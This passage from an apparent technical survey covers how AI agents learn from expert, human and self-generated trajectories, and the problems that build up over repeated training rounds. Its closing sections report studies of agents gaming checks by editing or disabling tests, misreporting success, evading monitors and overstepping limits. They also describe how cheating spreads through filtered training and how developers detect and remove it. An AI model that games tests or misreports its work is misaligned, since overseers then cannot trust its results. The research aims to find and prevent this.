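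The human and synthetic data also differed in ways that had little to do with the people's skill. Reasoning was added to the human recordings afterwards, and the researchers suspect that its style and quality differed from the reasoning in the synthetic data. People scrolled by varying amounts, while the synthetic agent always scrolled by one full screen. In the full dataset, human trajectories average 20.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for those from the single Gemini agent. The comparison of the larger sets allowed only 30 steps per test task, which may have penalized an agent that had learned to take as many steps as people do.

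The judging may also have favoured the synthetic data, because the researchers filtered it with the judge from WebVoyager, one of the benchmarks they later used to test the agent. The advantage on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge, suggests that this explains only part of the result.

An agent trained to copy a teacher can still perform worse than the teacher. One such agent, with 8 billion parameters, scored 78.2% on WebVoyager and 42.3% on DeepShop, while its teacher scored 85.6% and 55.3%. Some of the gap comes from the agent's smaller size and its reliance on screenshots.

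### Learning from actions that nobody judged

An agent can also learn from its own actions without knowing whether they were right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, started with expert trajectories. At each step, the agent proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, carried them out and recorded what happened. The method needs no rewards or filter, but the environment has to let the agent return to each step and try another action.

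The researchers used the results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by minimizing

$$L(\theta)=-\sum\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

before it learns from the expert's actions. An agent that once entered an invalid date on a booking site would learn what error message to expect. In self-reflection, the agent compares the outcome of its own action with that of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. For instance, it might note that the red shirt it chose costs $30 and the user's limit is $20. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action, so its own worse action never becomes a target.

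The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Expert trajectories only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
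| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (web tasks) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

World modelling and self-reflection both beat plain imitation on every benchmark with all three models, although some gains were small. On WebArena-Lite, the improvement was about six of the 165 tasks. World modelling did best in predictable environments, and self-reflection did best where the agent had to satisfy several constraints at once.

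The agent's exploration partly replaced expert data. On WebShop, the methods did better with an eighth of the expert trajectories than imitation did with all of them. On ALFWorld, they needed half of the trajectories to do so. In household tasks set in unfamiliar surroundings, world modelling raised the same Llama model's score from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than in familiar surroundings.

Seeing the consequences of its actions was important to the agent's performance. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. But the method only partly addresses compounding errors, because each alternative takes the agent a single step away from the expert's path and so doesn't show it how to recover after ten steps in the wrong direction.

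### Self-made tasks against human-written ones

So far, people or stronger models have supplied the tasks even where the agent supplied the attempts. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues had one model do both. In one role it breaks a working code repository and weakens the tests to hide the bug. In the other, it sees the removed tests and has to repair the code. Both roles share the same weights and learn through reinforcement learning. If $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid bug is

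$$r=\begin{cases}-0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bug that one attempt in eight fixes gets a reward of 0.775, while one that half of the attempts fix gets only 0.1. This reward favors bugs that are hard but possible to repair, but it made little difference compared with rewarding any valid bug.

The base model had 32 billion parameters and no earlier reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks than the same base model trained on bug reports and tests that people had written or checked, with the same repositories and settings. It did so even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-play model had practised only on tests.

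Wei and colleagues conclude that self-made tasks provide a richer training signal. In another of their experiments, a model trained only to repair a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play did worse than one trained with full self-play. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from tasks that keep changing with the agent, and not just from who wrote them. Human-written tasks also often have tests that require behaviour the bug report never mentions. Self-made bugs avoid this problem because the agent is given the tests as its instructions.

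This method still depends on human work. People wrote the repositories, most of the tests and the correct code that each bug replaces. When the researchers simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It produced better tasks when told to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes from the repository's history.

The researchers also warn that self-play could eventually stop being useful. A capable bug-writer could earn high rewards by writing a test that fails at random, from which the repairer learns nothing, or by making one narrow kind of bug ever more obscure. They recommend keeping the tasks close to real code and limiting how far the bug-writer moves from its original instructions.

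### Mixing the sources

Most practical recipes combine expert data with the agent's own outputs. Training on expert data first gives the agent enough skill to succeed sometimes, and training on its own attempts then extends that skill. *BrowserAgent* and *Marathoner*, described earlier, both start with teacher trajectories.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined why an agent might need a teacher. The student, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to fix each of 63 automatically generated bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and passed every attempt on 3, so it could learn from comparing its own attempts on only the other 13. A teacher, Qwen3.6-35B, solved 17 of the 47 at least once. The researchers briefly trained the student on the teacher's solutions, then retested it on five previously unsolved bugs. It solved three of them on some attempts.

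The method trains the student on the teacher's solutions only when the student fails all four attempts at a task and the teacher succeeds at least twice. The student then tries the tasks again. Where it now succeeds on some attempts but less often than the teacher, it continues with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Another model, trained separately from the same base model, writes new bugs and earns a reward for those that meet either condition. The table compares this method with other approaches, using the self-play results from after the second round.

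| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Teacher trajectories only | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play only | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with teacher solutions added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Self-play with targeted teacher solutions | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

Teacher data did better than self-play on bug fixing, the kind of task the agent had trained on. On the more varied terminal tasks, which none of the methods trained on, self-play helped and teacher data apparently didn't. The mixtures did best overall. However, scores varied by one to two points between repeated tests of the same model, and the researchers did not report repeating the training. The targeted mixture's 7.4-point lead over teacher data on Terminal-Bench is more convincing than its 0.9-point lead on SWE-bench Pro, which is too small to rely on.

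The researchers also removed one ingredient at a time. In the first round, training only on the teacher's solutions gave a higher SWE-bench Pro score than reinforcement learning alone, 29.1% against 28.5%. In the second round, reinforcement learning scored higher, 31.4% against 30.4%. These differences are also small, but they are consistent with a teacher mattering most at the start.

A teacher can help even if it isn't better than the student overall. Liang and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which solved slightly fewer tasks than the untrained student but not the same ones. After training, the student solved 208 of 688 tasks, up from 195. Neither model had solved 25 of those 208 before, but some of the 25 may be due to luck, since an untrained model would also solve some new tasks on a second attempt.

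People could replace the teacher in such a mixture, and switching partway through an attempt could reduce their work. A person who took over halfway through a 100-step attempt would record 50 steps instead of 100, starting from a situation the agent had reached. They would need time to understand what the agent had already done, so the time saved could be less than half. A filter could also identify the tasks that the agent never solves, where human demonstrations are most useful. None of these experiments used people to make such corrections.

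### Why the best source differs

The agent's starting ability explains some of these results, but the share of training tasks it can solve at all seems to explain more. The table compares the experiments that fine-tuned an agent on its own successes. In the first row, the change is relative to training on teacher data alone.

| Experiment | Score before own data | Training tasks with a success | Change in points |
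|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, free choice of commands, 32 billion parameters | 15.3% | At most 36% | −6.6 |
| SWE-Gym, fixed stages, 7 billion parameters | 7.0% | Not reported | +3.0 |
| SWE-Gym, fixed stages, 32 billion parameters | 19.0% | Not reported | +0.7 |
| AppWorld, one collection | 39.2% | 97% | +8.7 |
| AppWorld, repeated collection | 39.2% | Not reported | +19.1 |

A higher starting score did not guarantee a larger gain. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more than the 32-billion-parameter one in the same setup, and GLM-4.6, which started at 60.8% on SWE-bench Verified, gained an average of only 1.6 points from its own filtered trajectories in *daVinci-Agency*. On AppWorld, the agent found a solution to almost every training task, so filtering could improve its behaviour across nearly all of them, but in the first SWE-Gym experiment, nearly two-thirds or more of the tasks contributed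 none of the agent's own trajectories.

The verifiers also differed. AppWorld's tests reject an attempt that makes an unrelated change, while a coding agent can pass its tests even after looping and editing the wrong files. A weaker verifier strengthens the case for starting with a competent teacher, because the teacher's successful trajectories contain fewer bad steps that filtering would leave in.

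Supervised data most clearly underperformed the agent's own filtered outputs when it differed in form from what the agent has to do. The AppWorld programs left out the investigation the agent must carry out, and the human web recordings came without reasoning and used some actions that the agent rarely learned to perform. In contrast, expert trajectories that the agent can follow step by step, such as those from Claude and GPT-4o in SWE-Gym, produced large gains from a few hundred examples.

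Training an agent on its own attempts replaces human work with computing, so the budget matters. Chen and colleagues trained their best AppWorld agent in 42 hours on 16 GPUs, while Wei and colleagues used 512 GPUs for a standard self-play run. Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 teacher trajectories because they could not afford to sample more. For a small project whose agent rarely succeeds, buying a few hundred good teacher trajectories is likely to help more than spending the same money on the agent's own attempts.

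## What repeated rounds do to skills and variety

Once an agent succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, a developer can repeat the training, each time using fresh attempts from the improved model. A weak filter can let cheating grow from round to round, but other problems build up even if every kept trajectory is correct. Easy tasks come to dominate the training data, the agent settles on fewer ways of solving them, and skills missing from the data weaken.

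### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

Suppose an agent attempts every task 30 times. A task it solves 90% of the time supplies 27 training examples on average, while a task it solves 3% of the time supplies about one. The easy task therefore has 30 times as much influence on training, even though the agent has far more to learn from the hard one.

Capping the number of examples per task reduces the imbalance. The table shows the average number of examples from three tasks under different caps. The last column is calculated for a filter that keeps every success and 2% of failures.

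| Cap per task | From a task solved 90% of the time | From one solved 30% of the time | From one solved 3% of the time | Share from the hardest task | False positives with the imperfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 9 | 0.9 | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 0.9 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 23% | 13% |

Keeping at most four attempts per task, twice the limit in SWE-Gym's successful setup, discards about three-quarters of the correct attempts the developer has already paid for. It also raises the share of false positives, because hard tasks produce more failures that the filter can mistake for successes.

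Experiments on mathematics show the same imbalance. *DART-Math* (2024) found that the share of the hardest problems fell by 51.1% when rejection sampling enlarged a standard training set. The imbalance also persists across rounds. In *AdaSTaR* (2025), 72.4% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later. Favouring harder problems made the data more varied but led to more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, as expected from the last column of the table.

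Developers can also change how many attempts the model makes at each task. *HS-STaR* (2025) divided problems into three levels of difficulty and used the whole sampling budget on one level at a time. A model with 3 billion parameters learned most from problems at the edge of its ability. Adjusting the number of attempts avoids throwing away successes on easy problems, but developers first have to estimate each problem's difficulty.

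For agents, a bias towards easy tasks is partly a bias towards short ones. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found that self-generated mathematics data contained fewer hard problems and shorter solutions than the original data. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that cannot recover from errors would succeed, on average, in about 27 of 30 attempts at a 10-step task, but in only 0.2 of 30 at a 500-step task. Longer trajectories partly offset this because they contain more steps to train on. The 10-step task would supply about 270 steps, a 100-step task 1,100 and the 500-step task 100, so tasks of medium length would dominate the training data.

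### Fewer ways of solving a task

In theory, a perfect filter doesn't favour one correct approach over another, because it scales up the probability of every success by the same factor. In practice, the developer trains on a small sample, and a rare approach may be missing from it by chance. Let $D_0$ be the probability that two successful attempts at a task use different approaches. If the model reproduces its $n$ kept examples exactly, the expected value after $r$ rounds is

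$$\mathbb{E}[D_r]=D_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^r$$

After three rounds, 42% of the original variety remains with four examples per task, compared with 89% with 27 examples. A tight cap on examples per task therefore also speeds up the loss of variety on easy tasks. Real models learn from many similar tasks at once, which should slow the loss.

Sampling at a low temperature has a stronger effect because it always favours the more common approach. If an agent chooses between two equally good approaches 70% and 30% of the time, sampling at temperature 0.7 changes the split to 77/23 in the first round. After three rounds, the split is 92/8.

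Researchers measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate on one task from 30% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. Later rounds then get no training examples from the second task.

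*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer when given many attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before reinforcement learning than after it.

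Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. A lack of randomness isn't the whole explanation either, because raising the trained model's temperature recovered only part of the loss. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

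These experiments used reinforcement learning, not filtered fine-tuning. Filtered fine-tuning may reduce variety at least as quickly, since Xiong and colleagues found that training only on successes did so sooner than GRPO.

### Why agents may not narrow in the same way

Yue and colleagues studied single responses and suggested that interaction with an environment might produce different results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 questions in which the agent must search once to learn what to search for next, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the original agent solved 77 and the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81.

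The difference is too small to be conclusive. The trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. An agent fine-tuned on expert trajectories for the same training questions solved only 73, but the researchers had assembled those trajectories from the dataset's annotations instead of recording real attempts.

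Stronger evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). On four interactive benchmarks, agents trained with reinforcement learning continued to outperform the original models as the number of attempts increased. The original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained agent's individual actions, but the trained agent was much more likely to produce the whole successful sequence.

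Training can make a long task solvable in practice without teaching the agent any new action, by making it more likely to take the necessary steps. If an agent has a 50% chance of taking each of 20 necessary steps, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Raising the chance to 80% per step gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

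However, the trained agent had mainly become better at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same situations, it chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on a programming benchmark and 42.8% in a grid game called FrozenLake. After they inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained agent's advantage shrank or disappeared when they limited the number of turns, which a developer who tests only with a generous turn limit could miss.

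Outside help can also counteract narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, adds teacher guidance on them, then continues with reinforcement learning. This raised both single-attempt success and pass@256 for models from three families.

### Losing skills that the data leaves out

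All of a model's skills depend on the same weights, and the training objective for filtered self-training doesn't penalize damage to skills that are missing from the data. Small declines in those skills can therefore add up over repeated rounds. Singh and colleagues limited this by restarting from the base model in every round, which helped on a benchmark they had not trained for.

A skill that deteriorates unnoticed can also undermine later training. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a form of self-training called OEL, in which the model summarizes each finished attempt and uses the summary as a hint. The model is then trained to make the same predictions without the hint as it makes with it. They ran three rounds with two Qwen3 models on household tasks in familiar and new rooms and on a crafting game. The table shows the average change in success rate from the untrained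 models, in percentage points.

| Method | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | +1.2 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| OEL | +9.1 | +7.0 | −5.2 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | +14.1 | +18.5 | +21.5 |

Filtered fine-tuning was fairly stable but achieved little. OEL started well and then did harm, apparently because the model was losing its ability to use hints. ReSAIL trains mainly on the steps where the hint changes the model's predictions most, and adds a penalty for changing how the model behaves with hints:

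$$L=L_{\text{selected steps}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\text{new model with hints}\,\|\,\text{previous model with hints}\right)$$

Without the penalty, the smaller model's success rate when given hints fell from 61.5% after the first round to 44.8% after the third. With it, the rate rose from 58.9% to 70.3%.

The penalty may work largely by keeping the new model close to the previous one. Applying it to predictions without hints gave a final success rate of 65.9% on tasks in new rooms, almost as high as the 67.2% from applying it to predictions with hints. A similar penalty could protect other skills in filtered self-training if the developer includes examples of them.

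### When training on model text leads to collapse

Model collapse is the progressive deterioration of models trained on text from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, then training each new model on the previous one's unfiltered output. Rare content disappeared first, and later models predicted the original text less and less accurately.

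Sampling error is one cause of lost variety. A fact that appears in one in 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only from that sample, it cannot recover the fact, and each further round can lose other rare facts.

Keeping the original data prevents such losses from becoming permanent. In the same study, retaining 10% of the original text made the deterioration much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect for linear regression, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. If each round's data replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. If new data is added to everything collected before, the error after $r$ rounds is at most

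$$E_r\le E_1\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{i^2}<1.65\,E_1$$

however many rounds follow. For an agent, the equivalent is to keep demonstrations, teacher data and earlier successes in the training mixture instead of using only the latest attempts.

Filtering outputs with an answer key or a good test suite stops wrong answers from accumulating, but it doesn't bring back correct approaches that the model has stopped producing.

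Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested whether larger models also deteriorate. In each of three rounds, they had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generate a billion tokens of general text, then trained each model further on its own text. Average scores on six benchmarks fell by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model and how much original text they used to prompt it. The researchers call this model collapse, but the decline is mild compared with the earlier results on small models.

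They also tried filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The 7-billion-parameter model generated three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the average scores were 59.8%, 59.9% and 59.5%, compared with 59.9% for the original model and 59.5% without a filter. Keeping the middle third avoided the decline but brought no improvement. They did not report later rounds with these filters, which might still have slowed the decline over time.

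Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on information that people build into the process. Their result supports this for general text filtered by the model's own predictions. It is weaker evidence about agents, whose environments can provide new information even when nobody has written an answer key.

### Self-judged training in seven games

*S³Gym* (2026) tested an agent that gets information from an environment but has to judge its own progress. Qwen3-8B played easier versions of seven text-based games and scored its own actions. Training kept the high-scoring actions and removed or corrected the others. The researchers then tested 19 successive versions of the model on stricter versions of the games.

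The results varied widely by game. In Trust Evolution, a strategy game against varied opponents, the score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and averaged 8.7 after training began. The model barely improved at a chess-based game, scored one point in Snake on three of the 19 tests, and stayed at zero in three other games. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score dropped from 23 to 6 after the first update and was exactly 6 in every later test, which suggests that the model had settled into one poor way of playing.

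Differences between practice and testing may have contributed. In the practice version of Snake, for example, hitting a wall had no effect, but in the test it ended the game. An agent could therefore score well in practice without learning to avoid walls.

More accurate self-scoring might not have been enough. Seven other models also scored themselves, but used their experience in prompts instead of training on it. How closely their scores matched the true rewards had almost no correlation with later improvement (−0.01).

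### Two cycles that improved an agent

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on open-ended research tasks. The model wrote instructions for dividing a task among several copies of itself, carried them out, compared the results and revised the instructions. Once it found a good division of labour for a task, it made 18 attempts and ranked them. The researchers trained it on up to 15 of these, without showing it the instructions, so that it would learn to organize the work unprompted. One of the nine training tasks supplied no examples because the model never found instructions that beat its starting point.

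Judge models from two other families compared the trained model's outputs with the original's on three new tasks. The trained model won 53.9% of verdicts after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The next table shows results on the research benchmark MLR-Bench and two coding benchmarks.

| Measure | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench score, out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
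| Papers finished, out of 60 | 31 | 36 | 50 |
| Average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The MLR-Bench score rose because the agent finished more papers, not because the papers got better. Unfinished papers score zero, so the rise still reflects a real improvement in completing long tasks. The small declines in coding are within the variation between trials, but a decline is also what we would expect if the model was losing skills outside its training data.

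Filtering probably contributed little to these gains, since the ranking removed only a few of the 18 attempts at each task. The new information came mainly from how the model produced the attempts. On 110 attempts without special instructions, the original model delegated work to a copy of itself once, while the model trained for two cycles did so 87 times. When the researchers told both the original model and the model trained for one cycle to form a team, the trained model's win rate across all 11 tasks was 53.5%, down from 62.4% without that instruction. Much of the first cycle's benefit therefore came from the model forming teams without being told to, which the original model could already do when instructed.

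### Whether the gains shrink

Returns may diminish because each round uses up the easiest improvements and brings new problems. Patel and colleagues' web agent gained nothing from its second round, and Song and colleagues found that a model's advantage in checking its own answers almost disappeared within two or three rounds. Lambert (2026), writing more broadly about AI laboratories in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects models to become central to developing their successors but progress to look more linear than exponential. Lambert argues that automated research is good at improving one measurement, whereas building a better model means improving many at once, and the last few percentage points are hard to gain without damaging other skills.

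The strongest argument against this is that small gains in reliability can have large effects on long tasks. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times as long. The agent then begins to produce training data from longer tasks that it used to fail. A better agent may also be better at judging and designing its own training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model's agreement with outside judges rose from 73% to 93% over two cycles, although it was trained only to do the tasks.

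Their second cycle also appeared to help more than the first. The twice-trained model beat the once-trained one in 60.8% of verdicts, while the once-trained model beat the original in 53.9%. But the 53.9% comes from only 30 pairs of outputs and has a standard error of roughly 9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that some systems have become better at producing their next improvement in limited settings, but that no study has established reliable acceleration.

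## Cheating and lost safety habits that pass the filter

Filtered self-training can make an agent worse in ways its pass rate doesn't show. If a shortcut passes the check more often than honest work, every round of training makes the shortcut more common. And if the check doesn't test whether the agent refuses harmful requests or avoids risky actions, those habits can fade while the pass rate keeps improving.

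### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose an agent uses a shortcut, such as editing the tests, in 1% of its attempts. The shortcut passes the check 95% of the time, and honest work passes 60% of the time. If training reproduces the kept data exactly, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{q_r}{1-q_r}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^r$$

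Here $q_r$ is the share of attempts that use the shortcut after $r$ rounds. The odds that an attempt uses it start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.58 each round, so they are about even after ten rounds. The table assumes that the shortcut never completes the task, that every honest attempt that passes the filter does complete it, and that honest attempts get no better or worse over the rounds.

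| Rounds | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that really succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 30% |
| 15 | 91% | 92% | 5% |

A developer who tracked only the pass rate would think that training was going well.

The shortcut spreads faster on harder tasks. If honest work passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would need about 85 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If honest work passed only 5% of the time, as it might on a very long task, the odds that an attempt uses the shortcut would grow 19-fold per round, and the shortcut would make up 78% of attempts after two rounds.

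### How often agents cheat now

A starting share of 1% is realistic for the best current agents and low for many others. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

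Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Teacher data from one of the worst models would therefore contain far more than a trace of cheating.

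Cheating rates also depend on the kind of work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of the two main problems, evading monitors and misreporting success, in about 2% of sessions each. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found a much higher rate on tasks that take people eight hours or more, with cheating in at least 16% of successful runs, which are the runs an outcome filter would keep.

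Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

### Countdown-Code: what a 1.2% seed did

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measured the effects of a small amount of cheating in the training data. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem honestly by writing a correct expression, or cheat by making the test always return "True" or changing the target to something easier. The researchers could tell the two apart exactly, because checking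 the arithmetic against the original problem is trivial.

OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions, sometimes cheating when it couldn't find an answer. The 15,599 solutions that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of the solutions kept, or roughly 187, were cheats, so the filter's precision was close to 99%.

After fine-tuning on this data, the student models still almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, rewarding any solution that passed the test. In the susceptible models, cheating rose sharply within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely output. Without the fine-tuning stage, the same reinforcement learning had led only two of eight models to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them.

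The students also learned a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat on its own during reinforcement learning, changed the target number instead.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But when the researchers used a smaller set of 2,000 examples and raised the proportion of cheats to 5%, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time. That set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, so for this model the proportion seems to have mattered more than the number.

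The tendency carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark, some solutions passed the visible tests by cheating, such as by copying the expected answers into the code. Their share of all passing solutions rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A model judged which solutions were cheating, and its agreement with people was moderate to substantial.

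The initial cheating in this experiment came from a teacher, and reinforcement learning increased it. Khalifa and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning, though each round would also reward whatever passed the filter. Their task takes a single response, and its cheats are obvious to anyone who compares the files, but cheating would be harder to find if it were spread over a hundred steps.

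### Removing cheats before and during training

The researchers compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but some also stopped the model from solving problems honestly.

| Remedy | Honest success in later training |
|---|---|
| Removing the cheats before fine-tuning | Rises to about 78%, the best result |
| Reducing the reward for detected cheating | Recovers and keeps improving |
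| A prompt that forbids changing the tests | Settles near 40% |
| A stricter version of that prompt | Falls to zero |
| A prompt that tells the model to cheat, used only in training | Falls, then partly recovers |

Removing the cheating solutions kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still there. Removing them requires an exact check of every solution, but only once. Reducing the reward for cheating needs only a program that detects edits to the files, but the program has to run throughout training.

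Most tasks have no exact check, but a developer can close a suspected loophole and see whether the solution still passes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels cheats this way. For a coding agent, closing the loophole could mean restoring the original tests before running them. If the model may have copied an answer hidden in its prompt, the developer can replace that answer with a wrong one and see whether the model fails.

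A filter for conduct, such as the one Gao and colleagues combined with a filter for results, can make cheating less common without catching every cheat. In the opening example, the shortcut becomes less common once the filter removes more than 37% of the attempts that use it, because those attempts then pass less often than honest ones. But when honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the filter has to remove about 95% of the attempts that use the shortcut. Conduct filters therefore need to be most accurate on hard tasks, where conduct is also hardest to judge.

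The average detection rate can also hide a type of cheating that the filter misses. If a filter catches every edited test but no copied answers, copied answers will keep spreading. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a check with added monitors is still an imperfect reward and training still pushes the model to exploit the remaining flaws. A developer therefore has to keep looking for new shortcuts after each round.

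Reviewers can look for cheats by auditing a random sample of the kept trajectories. If 1.2% of those trajectories are cheats, a sample of 250 has a 95% chance of including at least one. *AgentHorizon*'s reviewers took 15 minutes for a similar judgment, and at that rate the audit would take about 63 hours. The sample would contain about three cheats on average, which is enough to identify the problem. Removing only those three would leave nearly all the cheats in the data, so the benefit comes from using them to write a rule that finds the rest.

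Reviewing only the trajectories that a program has flagged takes less time but can miss unfamiliar cheats. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its transcript tool reported, but it warns that the tool may have missed others. Developers can also plant shortcuts that a program can detect reliably, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does for terminal tasks. They could run such tasks after each round to see whether the agent is becoming more willing to cheat, without judging ordinary trajectories.

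### Correct answers that still teach cheating

Removing every cheat may not be enough if the remaining trajectories come from a model that was told to cheat. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs for problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating it as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and it used one 28% of the time.

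They then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a model judge and partly by hand. This left 146. They trained the model on these but left out the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training. When they trained it on honest solutions with the instruction still in place, it cheated less.

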